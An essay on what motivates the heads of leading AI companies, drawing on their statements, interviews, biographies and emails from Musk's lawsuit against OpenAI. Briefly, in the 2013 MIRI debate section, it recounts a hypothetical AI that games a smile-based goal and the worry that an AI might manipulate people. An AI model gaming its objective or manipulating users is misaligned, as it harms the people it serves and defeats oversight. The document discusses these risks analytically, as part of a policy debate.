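# The motives of frontier AI leaders and how personal incentives may shape what they build

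## The people, the companies and the question of motive

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a small group of founders and chief executives decides much of what these frontier companies, or labs, build and how fast. Most of these leaders have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet all of them are building it. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asked in September 2026 what such a warning means from people who are still competing to make the technology more powerful. Part of the answer depends on what the leaders want, and on whether they would have built more slowly or more carefully if they had wanted something else.

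### The leaders

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one of its founders. Greg Brockman, another founder, is its president.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), Amodei studied physics at Princeton, turned to biology after his father died of hepatitis C in 2006, and later became OpenAI's vice-president of research. He co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei, who is its president, and with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All seven founders came from OpenAI.

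Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said the company would change its name again, to SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026).

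Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and planned to spend up to $72 billion on AI in 2025.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Chinese company that gives its models away for others to run and modify. He made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and he seldom appears in public. He is a useful comparison because he works under a different government and has different investors from the other leaders.

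### How the companies arose from one another

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In his survey of the companies, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement committed the company to research on general AI. In 2015 Altman, Musk, Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, in large part to reach general AI before Google and Hassabis, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts that the Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 and set up Anthropic because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. Musk started xAI in 2023. Three times, people who distrusted an existing developer started another. Meta and DeepSeek instead grew out of businesses that were already profitable, in advertising and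 trading respectively.

### What the companies are racing towards

Most of these companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their leaders define it differently. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), Hassabis described AGI as software that performs "at human level", while Altman said that it would "outperform humans" and on another occasion called it a "weakly defined term". Amodei dislikes the term. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition in *Against racing to AGI*, under which AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Because AGI is so loosely defined, a leader's claim that it is near is hard to check, and such a claim helps to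 raise money.

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to go faster, or to take more risk, because rivals might arrive first. This pressure can exist whatever a company's leader wants. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that companies may have some profit motive to develop safe AI if customers or regulators demand it, but warns that fierce competition may distort how they weigh costs and benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing more narrowly, as making decisions about AI development mainly in order to reach AGI before others. Because this definition depends on motive, two companies could release the same models on the same dates and only one of them would be racing.

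### Motives, incentives and signals

A motive is what a person wants and acts to get. An incentive is what a person stands to gain or lose from a decision, whether or not it influences them. Brockman, for example, has acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $20 billion. The stake gives him a strong incentive to see the company grow, but it doesn't show whether he would have run the company differently without it.

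Economists speak of an agency problem when someone decides on behalf of others whose interests differ from their own. The textbook case is a manager who spends shareholders' money on a larger office. The leader of a frontier AI company decides on behalf of a much wider group, whose members disagree. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, that it must also consider the interests of everyone its conduct materially affects. If a dangerous model harms people who own no shares and never used the product, they are part of the agency problem too, and they have the least power to correct it.

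A costly signal is an act that would be a sacrifice for anyone who didn't mean what they said, which makes it better evidence than words. Liang had told investors that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports, citing people with knowledge of the deal, that when DeepSeek first raised outside money, in June 2026, he put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) himself, close to half of the total. The investment makes it hard to believe that he was after a quick profit. But it also kept him in charge, so a founder who cared mainly about control would also have had good reason to make it.

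### Six candidate motives

Money is the most obvious motive. Anthropic's founders were each worth about $20 billion at the price at which the company first sold shares, in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks it too cynical to explain the competition between Altman, Amodei and Musk by money alone, since each already has plenty. This is a fair point about personal consumption, but it applies less to the company's need for money, because training a frontier model costs so much that even a leader with no interest in wealth has to chase revenue.

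Control as a motive means wanting to be the one who decides what the technology does and who may use it. Cowen's account centres on this. He uses "power" broadly to mean the ability to achieve one's ends before others achieve theirs, and he does not assume that the leaders intend to coerce anyone.

Fame and scientific ambition are hard to separate, because credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. When 暗涌Waves asked Liang in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) why a hedge fund would build large AI models, he gave the difficulty as a reason, saying that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next".

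The companies say their motive is to benefit humanity. OpenAI's original mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Supporters expect gains including cures for diseases and faster economic growth.

Leaders who distrust their rivals believe that someone worse will build the technology if they do not. Cowen finds this distrust throughout *The AGI Chronicles*, a 2026 book by the journalist Kevin Roose: Altman, Amodei and Musk each think the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Hassabis is suspected too. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made from outside DeepMind, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator". The feared rival may also be a state. In TIME's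 *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, Amodei describes his decisions as balanced on a knife's edge between building so fast that people lose control of AI and building so slowly that authoritarian countries get ahead.

The last possible motive is a longer life. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list slower ageing among the benefits that people expect from AGI, and a middle-aged leader who shares that hope has a personal reason not to delay it. The evidence for this motive is the weakest. Hassabis's interest in curing disease and the death of Amodei's father are consistent with it, but they fit a wish to help other people at least as well.

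### Why motives are hard to infer

Several different motives would usually lead to the same act. Cowen argues that the leaders see their selfish and altruistic aims as closely aligned, since each believes the world does best if his own company wins. He therefore recommends watching what the companies spend on computing power, which kept rising during the talk of a pause in 2026. This spending is good evidence that the leaders don't want to stop, but it does little to show why they want to continue, because a leader with any of the six motives would buy more computing power.

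Accounts of why OpenAI was founded differ. Axios describes a project that began out of fear of Google's dominance. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, the technology writer Brian Merchant accepts that Altman was sincere in saying that OpenAI had no business model. But he points to the seed money from billionaires, Amazon and venture capitalists, and argues that the lack of a business model at the start does not show that the founders gave no thought to profit. Both accounts fit the known facts, and some of the founders may have been motivated by both fear of Google and profit.

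People also misjudge their own motives. They tend to go easy on arguments for conclusions that benefit them, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. The head of an AI company stands to gain from believing that "the world is safer if my company leads." *Ego, Fear and Money*, a New York Times article that World Trade Scanner republished, observes that the people who say they are most worried about AI are among the most determined to create it. These people may not be lying, but if they have fooled themselves, they will pass any test of sincerity. Cowen's advice to believe leaders when they claim altruistic motives therefore resolves less than it seems to.

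Finally, outsiders see a selected record, because leaders choose what to say and to whom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that in its filing Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal business to investors. Leaks are also slanted. A transcript of remarks attributed to Liang, which circulated in July 2026, repeatedly mentions "restraint". But Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript is authentic, and that the audience was a group of potential investors.

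Journalists' portraits add another layer of selection. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses Roose's book and interviews into three types. Amodei is the "survivalist", who compares himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb before Germany did and then fought to restrain its use. Altman is the "seller", whose purpose even former colleagues don't understand, and Hassabis is the "scientist", who never wanted the race he is in. These types are useful as hypotheses, but they are one journalist's summary of another's inferences, and VandeHei himself cannot say whether the reckless rival Amodei fears is China or Altman.

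### The counterfactual test

One way to test a guess about a leader's motive is to ask whether the decision would have been different without it. Suppose a company has planned three months of safety testing for a new model, but the chief executive releases it after six weeks, when a rival is about to launch something similar. Each of the six motives would explain this choice.

| A leader who wants... | would release early because... | but would wait if... |
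| --- | --- | --- |
| money | sales begin sooner and the company's valuation rises | lawsuits over a faulty model would cost more than the extra sales |
| control | the market leader shapes the rules and habits that others follow | the release required giving a partner a veto over later models |
| fame or scientific credit | the first to publish gets the credit | the rival had already published the same result |
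| benefit to humanity | people get a useful tool sooner | testers found a serious danger to people outside the company |
| to keep a distrusted rival from winning | the rival would otherwise set the pace | the rival was a year behind, or had verifiably agreed to wait |
| a longer life | better models speed up medical research | the model was of no use to medicine |

If the leader did not want money, he would still release early for credit or to stay ahead of the rival, and removing any other single motive would also leave him enough reason to do so. Since no single motive was necessary, the early release is not evidence for any one of them in particular. The right-hand column shows what better evidence would look like. If the rival drops out and the company still cuts its testing short, distrust of that rival did not drive the decision. If testers report a danger to outsiders and the leader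 goes ahead anyway, concern for humanity was at least not decisive, unless he honestly thought the rival's model would be worse.

A related test is to imagine someone else leading the company. If any plausible successor would have released the model in the same week, because investors or competitors would have forced the decision, then the leader's motives made no difference to the outcome, even if outsiders could read them clearly. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) comes close to this view. It lists "Gabor's Law", the claim that people end up building everything that is technically possible, among the reasons for pursuing AGI. Taken strictly, the law would make it pointless to study motives, but it cannot determine how many weeks of testing a model gets, which is the kind of decision a chief executive makes.

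### What each kind of evidence could add

Public statements are easy to make, but they put a leader's commitments on record, and other people can compare them with what the leader does later. A statement that hurts the speaker's own company deserves more weight than one that helps it sell. Private messages and sworn testimony, such as the material that came out when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, can show what people told each other before they had to defend it in public. But lawyers on each side pick the documents that suit their case.

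Shareholdings, debts and pledges to give money away can show a leader's incentives, including how much the leader would lose by slowing down, but not whether those incentives affected the leader's decisions. Voting rights matter to the replacement test because the harder it is for a board or shareholders to overrule a leader, the more directly that leader's motives can affect the product.

A leader's conduct is most informative about his motives when his aims conflict, because he then has to give something up. The calls for an industry-wide slowdown in 2026 created several such conflicts. Umoh points out that Amodei's proposed limits depended on other companies joining in. Either a fear of losing to a less careful rival or a wish to avoid losing revenue would explain that condition.

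Formal models can show which differences in motive would change the speed of development, and so which of the six motives are worth distinguishing, but they cannot show what anyone wants. In experiments, researchers put people into simplified races and record whether they take the risks that the models predict, although the participants play for small sums and have no company to lose. Research on executives in other industries covers hundreds of leaders who differ in pay, ownership and temperament, so researchers can estimate how their decisions vary with those differences, but few of those executives believed that their product might kill everyone, including themselves.

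## What the leaders say they want

Altman, Amodei and Musk all spoke or wrote about the dangers of advanced AI before they ran AI companies. Hassabis has wanted to build general AI since at least 2010, when he co-founded DeepMind. Zuckerberg used to dismiss fears of catastrophe, and Liang has said little about them in public. Most of these men made their older statements when they had other jobs and less to gain, so those statements provide a baseline for judging what they say now.

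### Dario Amodei

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part in a long argument about how to keep AI from destroying humanity. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit devoted to that problem. MIRI's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defended the strategy against Karnofsky, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. MIRI (2014) later published a summary in which Amodei opposes Yudkowsky in every disagreement that names him.

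Yudkowsky asked the others to imagine an AI that learns to make people happy and measures its success by their smiles. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of this kind implausible. In the transcript that MIRI released with the summary, Amodei objected that an AI able to make people smile must already have a detailed model of them, so it would be odd if its programmers had given it such a brittle goal. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make disabling mistakes about how the world works. Yudkowsky replied that although an AI has to work to be safe, it can work without being safe.

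Amodei treated the danger as real and proposed precautions, such as limiting how much an AI remembers between answers so that it has less opportunity to manipulate people. But he and Karnofsky thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety. When Yudkowsky doubted that a president would still act on a scientist's warning, as Roosevelt had acted on Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb, Amodei answered that Barack Obama had given the biologist George Church $100 million.

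*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) is an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, from when Amodei was one of about 55 people at OpenAI and worked mainly on safety. Amodei said he had moved from physics and neuroscience to AI because he wanted to understand intelligence, and building parts of it had come to look more promising than studying "the messiness of the brain". He also hoped that human-level AI could give people control over their own biology and perhaps end disease and war. He said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", which he expected to change what money meant.

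He saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity, but he disagreed with those at MIRI who thought it likely. He called it a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme event, and compared his safety work to installing a fire alarm. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI came closer. He was not trying to slow AI down, and he suspected that his work might speed it up a little. He granted that more time would help safety, although some of the hardest problems might be solvable only in the last couple of years before AGI. He did not think he had much control over the pace anyway, because it depended on the whole field.

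Amodei, who leads Anthropic, published the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. He describes what he calls "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could arrive as early as 2026. He thinks it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he lists cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan among the possible results. He says he had until then written mainly about risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did. He also thought that an AI company's promises of wonders would sound like propaganda. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

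His hopes for biology barely changed between 2017 and 2024, and neither did his two main fears, that AI might go wrong by accident and that people might misuse it. But his estimate of the danger rose. In interviews in 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and in 2025 he said 25 per cent, which is hard to call a tail risk. His view of the pace of AI development changed too. As a researcher in 2017, he could reasonably say that it was out of his hands, but he now has some influence over it as the head of a leading company. In September 2026 he called on the companies to slow down together.

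### Sam Altman

Altman was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator when he published two blog posts on machine intelligence in February and March 2015, nine months before he and others announced OpenAI. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it could be dangerous without being malicious, because it might use up resources that people need while pursuing some other goal. In the second post he asked governments to regulate it, and wrote that ideally regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". His proposals included monitoring progress, requiring safeguards against accidents and paying for safety research.

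In "Reflections", published in January 2025, Sam Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and said the company was turning to superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to speed up scientific discovery and make the world much richer. That June, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the take-off had begun and that the world should first solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people really want over the long term) and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He still acknowledged the danger, but he no longer opened with it and treated it as a problem to solve on the way to abundance.

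Altman's views on regulation moved further. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. He also said that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. Two years later he told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Throughout, he held that superhuman AI is coming and that it matters a great deal who builds it first.

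### Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk

For over a decade, Hassabis has said that his aim is to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, by which he mainly means science and medicine. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he argued against moving fast and breaking things, and compared some of his fellow researchers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He told the Guardian in 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers built more tools like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. He has also proposed an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. His stated aims have changed the least of the six leaders', but he now runs the AI work of a company that puts its models into search, email and phones.

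Musk said in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that developing it was like "summoning the demon". He then helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the same month he registered the company that became xAI. He said he would pause development if he could but did not think a pause was realistic. He wanted xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking" system that tried to understand the universe, reasoning that it would find people too interesting to destroy.

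At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk gave a different kind of reason. He thought superintelligence would most likely turn out well, but had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Few leaders have admitted so plainly that curiosity motivates them, and this motive fits poorly with the claim that he entered the race to protect people.

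### Mark Zuckerberg and Liang Wenfeng

In 2017 Zuckerberg criticised people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI as negative and, in some ways, irresponsible. For years, the reasons he gave for investing in AI were commercial. In a July 2024 letter arguing for giving AI models away, he recalled how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and said he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He added that giving models away cost Meta little, because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

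A year later, in a letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own to help them with goals they chose. He said others in the industry wanted instead to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave people to live on a dole. He also mentioned "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He still wanted not to depend on rivals, but his support for open release weakened once he expected the models to be very capable.

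Liang told 暗涌Waves in July 2024, as he had in 2023, that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. He added that China could not always be a follower in AI, because the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation. He described publishing models as more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said it won the company respect and helped it attract talented people. He said almost nothing about catastrophe in either interview. His case is therefore a useful check on theories that link the race to fear of AI, since he is also building AGI but gives scientific difficulty and national pride as his reasons.

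### The argument that it had better be us

Most of the American leaders give roughly the same justification for building something they consider dangerous. They argue that someone will build AGI whatever they do, that the outcome depends heavily on who builds it, and that they should try to be at the front because they would be more careful, or fairer, than the others who might get there.

Amodei gave OpenAI's version of the argument in the 2017 interview with Wiblin, saying that safety researchers have to work at the forefront of AI and that an organisation at the forefront is also better placed to put safety measures into the final system. OpenAI's 2018 charter likewise said that advocacy alone would not be enough. Musk used the argument in 2023, when he said that a pause was unrealistic and that he would therefore build a better AI himself. In his 2024 essay, Amodei treats countries as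 well as companies as rivals. Zuckerberg largely leaves accidents aside and wants to forestall people who would centralise the technology. Liang's argument is similar only in form, because he thinks China should lead in AI but doesn't claim that a Chinese AGI would be safer.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that someone will build it anyway. This is probably true of any single company, since the others would carry on if it stopped, but it is less obviously true of all of them together. Each new company founded on this reasoning also makes the claim more true for the next. For example, OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried out its own chatbot within months. Hassabis has said he would have avoided this haste.

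According to Cowen, Altman, Amodei and Musk all distrust one another. They cannot all be right about being safer than their rivals, and none of them is a neutral judge. They may still be sincere, because people often rate their own judgement above that of competitors they know mainly through quarrels.

Even if every step is correct, the argument only supports having a careful developer near the front, not having that developer go as fast as possible. It also needs a condition under which the developer making it would stop. OpenAI committed in its charter to stop competing with and start helping another project that shared its values and took safety seriously, if that project came close to AGI first. The other leaders have seldom named a rival they would give way to.

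In 2017 Amodei also saw cooperation between labs as an alternative to the argument. He told Wiblin that he had long known some of DeepMind's founders, that OpenAI and DeepMind were sharing safety research, and that friendships between people at the major organisations made conflict less likely. He hoped later entrants would cooperate too, but admitted this would not be easy. Less than four years later, he left OpenAI to start a competitor.

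### What biographers infer

Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* is the fullest recent attempt to explain what motivates Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. Roose infers their motives from interviews and what colleagues told him, and VandeHei's three types are even more indirect.

VandeHei says that one can "fully trace" Amodei's warnings to the atomic bomb. Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and he compares himself to Szilard, who at first urged physicists to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret. The comparison fits how Amodei now describes his position, but the older texts suggest that his worry may have begun in the laboratory and that he later came to explain it through the bomb. Yudkowsky, not Amodei, brought up Szilard in the 2013 conversation. Four years later, Amodei explained his interest in safety with an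 example from his own engineering work, a speech recogniser that understood American accents perfectly after 10,000 hours of training but failed badly on British or Indian ones. He wanted to know how to build systems that don't fail silently like that.

Roose's picture of Altman is less flattering. Many former colleagues say that Altman tells different people different things. If they are right, his essays are poor evidence of his aims, because they mainly reflect what he thought a particular audience wanted to hear. This would also explain why he emphasizes the danger of AI more in some texts than in others. But some of these colleagues lost power struggles with him or left to compete with him. Altman may also have changed his mind between 2015 and 2025, which can look much the same from outside as adapting to his listeners.

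VandeHei infers that Hassabis wants recognition. He describes him as a scientist who expected researchers and world leaders to oversee AI and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems. Hassabis also doubted that making language models larger would work as well as it did, and VandeHei says he is now "scrambling to recapture his magic and glory". Hassabis himself talks about curing disease. He could have both motives, and a Nobel Prize for work on proteins fits both equally well.

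### The case that the warnings are sales talk

Critics have long suspected that the leaders' warnings serve their companies, and the suspicion grew when several leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this suspicion and argues against them. The first is that the warnings are advertising, because software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running an office. The second is that talk of extinction distracts the press from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is that the companies want regulatory capture, which means turning the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage, in this case by persuading governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI.

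The columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies do not need to capture these regulations because they created them. He rejects the term "regulatory capture" but still accuses the companies of shaping regulation to serve their own interests.

Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, has the most detailed commercial theory. Customers can easily switch chatbots. Every maker of AI gadgets he asked said they could change chatbot supplier with a click if prices rose. A company that spends billions on a better model therefore soon has to spend billions more, because a competitor overtakes it and takes its customers. The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese models that anyone can run would take the business anyway. Doctorow suggests that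 fear of superintelligence offers a way round both obstacles, since a frightened government might permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out. He calls such fear "criti-hype", in which critics repeat the industry's boasts but present them as bad news.

The advertising theory does not easily explain why some people who sell AI dismiss the warnings. Zuckerberg runs one of the largest advertising businesses in the world, and he spent years calling such warnings irresponsible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If talk of doom helped sell software, more companies would probably use it. The distraction theory does not easily explain why Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A company that wanted to keep near-term harms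 to ordinary people out of the news would be unlikely to publicise one.

Doctorow's theory is harder to dismiss, because the companies really would profit from less competition. It explains why the leaders might have joined forces in 2026, but not why Amodei worried about AI as a biophysicist in 2013. It also implies that spending on computing power should fall once an agreement takes effect, since that is the agreement's purpose. Spending was still accelerating when Cowen wrote in September. Doctorow was describing an agreement the companies wanted but did not yet have, so this doesn't refute him. If spending kept rising after a legal agreement to slow down, that would count heavily against his theory.

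### The case for sincerity

Alexander first replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 per cent or higher. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and now campaign about the danger, and to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

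Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he worked for Google for a decade before he resigned in 2023. The survey may also overstate the concern if worried researchers were more likely to answer it. But the theory that companies made up the fear still fails, because many people who have nothing to gain from the fear share it. A particular chief executive may not share it, and could still use other people's sincere belief in the danger to sell products.

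Alexander next argues that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The record supports him on Amodei, except that Amodei was less worried then. In 2013 he was the least alarmed kind of participant in a conversation about AI risk, and in 2017 he still thought things would probably turn out fine. His concern began early and grew as the technology improved, whereas a fear invented to promote Anthropic would have appeared suddenly around 2021. His stake in the industry grew over the same period, but AI systems also became far more capable than the ones he was discussing in 2017, and his earlier statements make that the more natural explanation.

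Some evidence suggests that Amodei acted on the concern before he had his own company. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired the lawyer Page Hedley in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

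Altman's record supports the same argument less well. He warned of extinction only nine months before OpenAI was founded, and by May 2015 he was privately discussing a rival to Google. His later change of mind about regulation doesn't fit well with either self-interest or sincere fear. If he had wanted licensing in order to shut out smaller competitors, he would have had good reason to keep asking for it in 2025, when OpenAI could have afforded to comply and most start-ups could not. But if his fears of 2015 still guided him, one would expect him to want more oversight as the technology he feared came closer.

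Early warnings about AI also brought some benefit to the people who gave them. OpenAI had no products in 2017, but taking the danger seriously helped it attract money and researchers. Amodei named Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz as donors. Moskovitz is a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation also paid for research into the risks of AI. Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined partly because OpenAI was a good place to think about safety. The phrase "before they had anything to sell" therefore describes Amodei in 2013 better than OpenAI in 2017, though this doesn't make the concern of OpenAI's founders false.

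Alexander also argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This argument has considerable merit, since a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites bans and lawsuits and gives its opponents a quotation to use against it. But the argument works best against a single plan to deceive the whole public. The same warning can put off one audience and attract another, and a leader who gives an honest warning may later find that it helps with recruits or officials and repeat it more often as a result.

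### Sincere about what?

Cowen agrees with Alexander that the leaders mean what they say about safety, and that regulatory capture is the wrong model. But he thinks they worry even more about "not being the ones to win the race". In his view, anyone who treats the leaders as authorities should conclude that who gets powerful AI matters most. He sees this as ordinary competition and a lot of ego, with higher stakes than usual, and is not alarmed by it. He would like all the companies to finish roughly level.

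Cowen's theory can be tested against the theory that leaders are motivated purely by safety. A leader who mainly fears the technology should want a slowdown whether his company is ahead or behind. One who mainly fears losing should favour a slowdown when it would let him catch up or preserve his lead. Musk called for a pause in March 2023, when he had barely begun and OpenAI was far ahead. Once xAI was running, he built it up as fast as he could. This fits both Cowen's account and Musk's own explanation, that he had wanted a pause and didn't get one, so we can't tell from his case alone which is right.

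The leaders' early warnings don't establish what guides their decisions today, because people can sincerely believe something and still give other considerations more weight. Amodei may have feared an AI catastrophe for thirteen years, and he might still release a model a month earlier than he would like because a competitor is about to release one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin, a fellow there, says the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. He can be right even if every leader who asked for a slowdown meant it.

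In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) interprets Amodei's call for a slowdown partly as "civilized self-deception", a reading between sincerity and cynicism. Goertzel has long promoted his own decentralised AGI project, so he too has a stake in how people see the large companies. Amodei's essays cannot confirm or refute this reading. It could be tested only if slowing down became possible but would do Anthropic real harm. Someone who had deceived himself would then find a new reason to wait instead of accepting the harm as a sincere person would.

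## What private records and sworn testimony show

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman made public the richest set of private documents on the founders' motives. The two sides had to exchange emails, texts and notes, and Brockman had to hand over his private journal. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

By then, Fortune (2026) reported, the case had narrowed to two claims: breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else). According to Time (2026), Musk portrayed the suit as an attempt to stop Altman from "stealing" a charity, while OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk wanted to harm a competitor. Each side therefore searched the same documents for evidence of the other's motives.

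### 2015 and 2016: the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost definitely not, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. He made this argument in private more than six months before OpenAI existed, which supports distrust of a rival as a founding motive. But Altman was also asking Musk for help, and he could guess which argument would appeal to a man who had compared AI to a demon seven months earlier.

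In June Altman proposed a five-person board made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. To remove some of the conflict of interest, he wanted researchers' financial rewards not to depend on what they built. He was less concerned about five unelected people, including himself, making the decisions. He also suggested waiting until the project was under way before publishing a letter about regulating AI.

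In November, Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding so that the project would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He eventually gave about $38 million. In an email that November, he also questioned the non-profit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it. OpenAI (2024) published this email to show that Musk had never insisted on a pure charity. His stated objection, however, was that paying staff partly in shares of Altman's investment firm, Y Combinator, would confuse their incentives.

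The founders' fear of Google was largely a fear of Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, describe Hassabis as a constant source of fear for OpenAI's leaders. Musk had little reason to feign this fear in a private email to an ally, so it was probably real. The emails contain no evidence for his accusation, however, so they don't show whether the fear was justified.

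The rivalry quickly made OpenAI more expensive to run. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the new staff large counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that pay went up by $100,000 the day after the launch. Musk wrote his email about his stress in reply to a question about salaries, and he told Brockman to go higher.

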